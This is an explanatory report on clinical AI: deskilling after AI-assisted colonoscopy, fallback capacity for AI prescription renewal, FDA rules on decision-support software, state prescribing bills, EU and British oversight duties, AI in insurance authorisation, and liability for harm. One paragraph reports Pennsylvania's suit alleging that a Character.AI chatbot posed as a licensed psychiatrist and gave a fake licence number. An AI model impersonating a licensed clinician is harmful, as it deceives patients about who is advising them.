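In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. After that, some examinations used the AI and others didn't, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

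| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive when they worked without it.

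That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. It used existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that tired doctors find less. The patients may also have differed, although adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect.

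The last row of the table is another reason for caution. This kind of AI has raised detection in most trials, but in this study doctors using it found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in both groups, or the doctors may have become less careful whether the AI was on or off, which would be worse. A better study would randomly assign doctors, not just examinations, to work with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it.

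Renewing a prescription isn't a visual skill, so doctors may not lose it in the same way. The worry about fallback still applies, because in the last stage doctors may get out of practice with ordinary cases, as radiologists might if AI took all the easy scans. Suppose this lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 40%. If the AI's error rate then rises back to its original 1%, and the hospital again has doctors review every renewal before it is approved, 0.6% of renewals would be both wrong and approved, up from 0.4% when doctors first reviewed them all.

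There may also be too few doctors to resume reviewing every renewal. If each review takes three minutes, 1,000 renewals a day need 50 hours of doctors' time. A service that grew expecting to need only a tenth of that can't find the other 45 hours a day at short notice. It would have to turn patients away, and some of them would run out of medicine.

A hospital can prepare for this by having each doctor do some of the work without AI every month and measuring how well they do it. It should also keep enough staff on call to review the riskiest drugs in full, and decide in advance which renewals can wait. For many long-term medicines, the easiest protection is to let patients renew a week or two before they run out, so that going back a stage can delay their renewals without making them miss a dose.

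## Legal limits and liability

The legal requirements for a clinical AI program depend largely on who receives its output and whether the program can act. Doctronic needed a waiver from Utah before its AI could renew a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet, but American companies often don't need to ask any regulator before selling software that recommends the same tablet to a doctor.

### When the FDA leaves advice alone

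In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support (software that advises on a patient's care) from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a program must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a published guideline.
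3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An exempt program therefore works by augmentation, at least on paper. But the exemption leaves out a great deal of augmentation.

| What the software does | Recipient | FDA's treatment |
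|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation that a report has already identified | Doctor | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Ranks the same treatments | Patient | Device |
| Detects atrial fibrillation in a heart tracing | Doctor | Device, because it analyses a pattern |
| Warns of sepsis | Nurse or doctor | Device, because it makes a specific finding and the decision is urgent |

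The fourth condition matters because a doctor who can't see why a program recommends one drug over another can only trust it or ignore it. The FDA recommends that developers disclose what data the program needs, how they built and tested it, and which of the patient's data were missing. In one FDA example, a program lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has time to think, but the program is still a device because it doesn't show which variables influenced the list.

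Software for urgent tasks fails this condition whatever it discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper as evidence, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The experiments with radiologists and hospital clinicians described earlier are better evidence, though they didn't test urgency.

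One of those experiments also casts doubt on the condition itself, because showing clinicians what the AI had relied on did not significantly protect them from its errors. Written reasons may be easier to check than highlighted images. But the exemption depends on what the developer designed the software to allow, so a program stays exempt even if its users never read the reasons.

Software for patients falls outside the exemption because the third condition requires the user to be a health care professional. This makes sense, since most patients lack the medical training to judge a drug recommendation. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, and device status depends on the maker's intended purpose. A company that presents its chatbot as a source of general information may therefore avoid device rules, even if people use it to decide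 whether to go to hospital.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. Since January 2026 the agency has accepted a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, such as one antibiotic for a particular patient. It also accepts some risk scores, such as an estimate of a patient's future risk of heart problems based on blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. The FDA still regulates software that predicts this risk for the next 24 hours.

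Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition for exemption. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against such software, but it could change that policy without a new law. Cooley describes the software as potentially exempt, which is broader than the guidance. A revised version of the guidance on 29 January made only a minor correction.

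In August 2026 the FDA proposed a more ambitious change, still under discussion, that would rate generative AI devices on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the independence scale runs from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors.

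This would fit the authority modes better than the present test does. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The discussion paper also proposes no separate rules for AI agents. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

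### Who may prescribe

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device, while the states decide who may practise medicine. The Associated Press reports that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. FDA authorisation of ADVOCATE's heart agents would therefore not automatically let them change prescriptions in every state. An insulin pump avoids this problem because a clinician prescribes the pump and the insulin, and the software adjusts delivery within that prescription.

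Utah's pilots are exceptions for now, and lawmakers disagree about whether to open prescribing to AI more widely:

| Proposal | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill H.R. 238 | AI could count as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it | In a House committee in July 2026 |
| Idaho and Iowa bills | A new board would license AI providers, in tiers based on autonomy | Both legislatures adjourned for 2026; passage not expected |
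| Illinois SB 2993 | Doctors could not let AI prescribe unless they kept full control and responsibility | In the state Senate; last recorded action February 2026 |
| Delaware HB 191 | No nonhuman entity can hold a licence as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant | Enacted April 2026 |

The federal bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would not authorise any particular AI. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Idaho and Iowa bills follow a model from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. They include a two-year provisional licence that would let a company treat patients under state supervision.

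The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that shortages and waiting times already harm patients, so delaying AI does harm too. That is a good reason to compare AI with the care people actually get, but it doesn't show that a particular system is ready for a licence. A similar model bill, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, separates "fully" autonomous AI from "supervised" AI, which carries out a diagnosis or treatment while a licensed person retains the ability to intervene. This is still automation, so a supervised licence would protect patients only if the supervisor had time to intervene.

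States are also restricting AI therapy. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Maine law that lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and limited support but not for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication. Because the law governs therapists, it may, oddly, prevent a therapist from offering a client a chatbot that the client can use at home.

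In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI under the state's medical practice law, alleging that a chatbot posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. Manatt Health notes in its mid-2026 tracker that the state can seek a court order without proving that a patient was hurt. No court had ruled against the company by then. A ruling for the state would make it harder for companies to rely on a disclaimer when their software poses as a doctor.

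### Human oversight in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

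These duties do not ban automation. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medicine. A hospital could therefore let software act without prior approval, provided that a competent person could intervene. A duty doctor who receives 200 notices an hour would struggle to do that.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

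The later date normally covers medical devices that need outside certification. The Act's stand-alone list, which has the earlier date, includes software that prioritises emergency calls. In the heart patch example, the oversight duty could therefore apply to the ambulance service's software eight months before it applies to the patch. In the meantime, EU device law still applies to the patch.

Great Britain is outside the AI Act and has no general AI law that imposes a similar oversight duty. It regulates medical software mainly as a device, through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and limits prescribing to qualified professionals. These rules allow some automation, such as the NHS's use of DERM to discharge patients. In October 2026 British and American regulators were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA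 officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Who approves and who refuses coverage

Authority is divided differently in insurance decisions. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for certain treatments before a patient has them. Software can read requests for authorisation quickly, but lawmakers have mostly insisted that a clinician be responsible for refusals.

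Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing AI review in a trial called WISeR. Private companies review a narrow set of services that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, associates with fraud, waste or potential harm to patients. The trial started on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington and runs until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

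| Rule | Approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR | The clinician-review requirement does not apply | A clinician must review it |
| Arkansas law of 2017 | A "qualified person" may approve | A physician licensed in Arkansas must decide |
| Georgia law, from January 2027 | AI may take part in the decision | A licensed provider must review and approve it |
| Utah law, from January 2027 | The rule on independent judgement does not apply | A health professional must decide, using independent judgement |

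*State AI Health Tracker* describes an Arkansas law that does not mention AI but still prevents an insurer from using AI alone to refuse a request.

It is sensible to treat refusals more strictly than approvals. A patient who can't afford to pay may go without care after a mistaken refusal, but the patient's doctor can still decide against a treatment that was approved by mistake. Approvals still cost money, though, and some of the services in WISeR can hurt patients who don't need them.

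Georgia's wording seems to let a clinician review and sign a refusal drafted by software, while Utah's requires a judgement that AI does not dictate. If a clinician signs 60 refusals an hour, neither law is likely to achieve much, since a minute isn't long enough to read most patients' records. Maryland requires insurers to report adverse decisions every quarter, including whether they used AI, and its insurance commissioner can investigate sharp increases. Regulators would learn more if insurers also reported how long each review took and how often appeals succeeded.

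WISeR's payment model is also a concern because companies receive a share of the savings they produce. If that share were 10%, a company would earn $1,000 when its refusal prevented a $10,000 procedure, and nothing for approving it. CMS believes companies will have reason to decide correctly the first time. It will monitor denials and cut payments for poor work, and it may remove a company, according to DLA Piper (2026). Patients and doctors can also appeal. But Jones Day's *CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests for Treatments* (2025) notes that similar payments caused problems in Medicare audits and that several states ban them for commercial insurance. A clinician's signature is a weak safeguard if the clinician's employer profits from each refusal, so auditors should check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

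### When a doctor follows bad advice

If the woman with diabetes receives a drug that her damaged kidneys can't clear and it injures her, liability depends partly on how the software was involved.

The law is settled when a program recommends a drug and the doctor agrees. Ordinary malpractice law applies, so an injured patient would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. Software does not remove the doctor's duty. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can also meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to protect the patient.

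It is less certain how judges and juries will treat AI advice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) predicted that doctors would be safest following usual care, even when the AI correctly recommended something else. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this kind of prediction by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Accepting AI advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of being held liable, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care did not similarly reduce it. Real juries may decide differently because they hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, while the participants judged written cases.

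A Missouri bill would extend malpractice to excessive reliance on AI, while a California bill, AB 2575, would stop developers and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software. The evidence that reviewers miss many errors better supports the California approach, because a developer can foresee those misses. The patient would still have to prove her case against the company. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in 2026, none of which had passed by mid-year.

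### When the software acts alone

If an autonomous program prescribes a drug that harms a patient, there may be no doctor whose decision the patient can challenge. The patient could sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product in defective-product claims. An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 expressly includes software. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held that full premarket approval by the FDA blocks many state-law claims, but most AI devices reach the market through FDA clearance, which is less demanding and does not usually block them.

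The AMA says developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it, for example by carrying insurance. Doctors, whom the AMA represents, would benefit from this policy, but the argument is sound where only the developer can test the program and correct it everywhere at once.

A developer can't control everything that affects how its software performs in practice, and a clinic may take blurred photographs or never arrange the eye appointment. The word "directly" in the AMA policy partly addresses this. A harder problem is that the policy gives developers a reason to avoid the autonomous label. A company could add a doctor who approves 100 decisions an hour, call the product advisory and leave the doctor with the blame. The policy would work better if it assigned liability to whoever actually had authority,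 judged by evidence such as how long reviewers had for each decision and how often they changed the result. Billing categories would be a poor substitute for that evidence because CPT calls some software autonomous even when a clinician must accept its recommendation before it takes effect.

### When a hospital joins two products

The hardest case is an injury that neither product would have caused alone. Suppose a hospital connects an agent that retrieves laboratory results to another that renews prescriptions. The first reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre and sends a value of 2.5. The second is designed for micromoles per litre, in which the same result would be about 221. It treats 2.5 as a very low value, detects no sign of kidney damage and renews the drug.

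Each developer can argue that its product worked as described. The hospital is the most obvious defendant because it chose to connect the two products and could have tested them together. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, and many states also hold them responsible for failing to run safe systems. But a developer might share liability if it advertised the two products as compatible, or if its agent accepted a number without a unit. How a court would divide responsibility would depend on the contracts, the instructions and the state's rules for sharing damages.

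Under EU rules, a hospital that deploys a high-risk AI system and substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties. Whether a simple connection counts as a substantial modification would depend on the facts.

Before connecting the products, the hospital should agree in writing with both developers on who checks the units, who tests each update and who pays if the connection fails. It should also keep the original result, the message between the agents and the software versions for longer than the EU's six-month minimum. Patients often have two years or more to sue, and without those records it may be impossible to show at which step 221 became 2.5.
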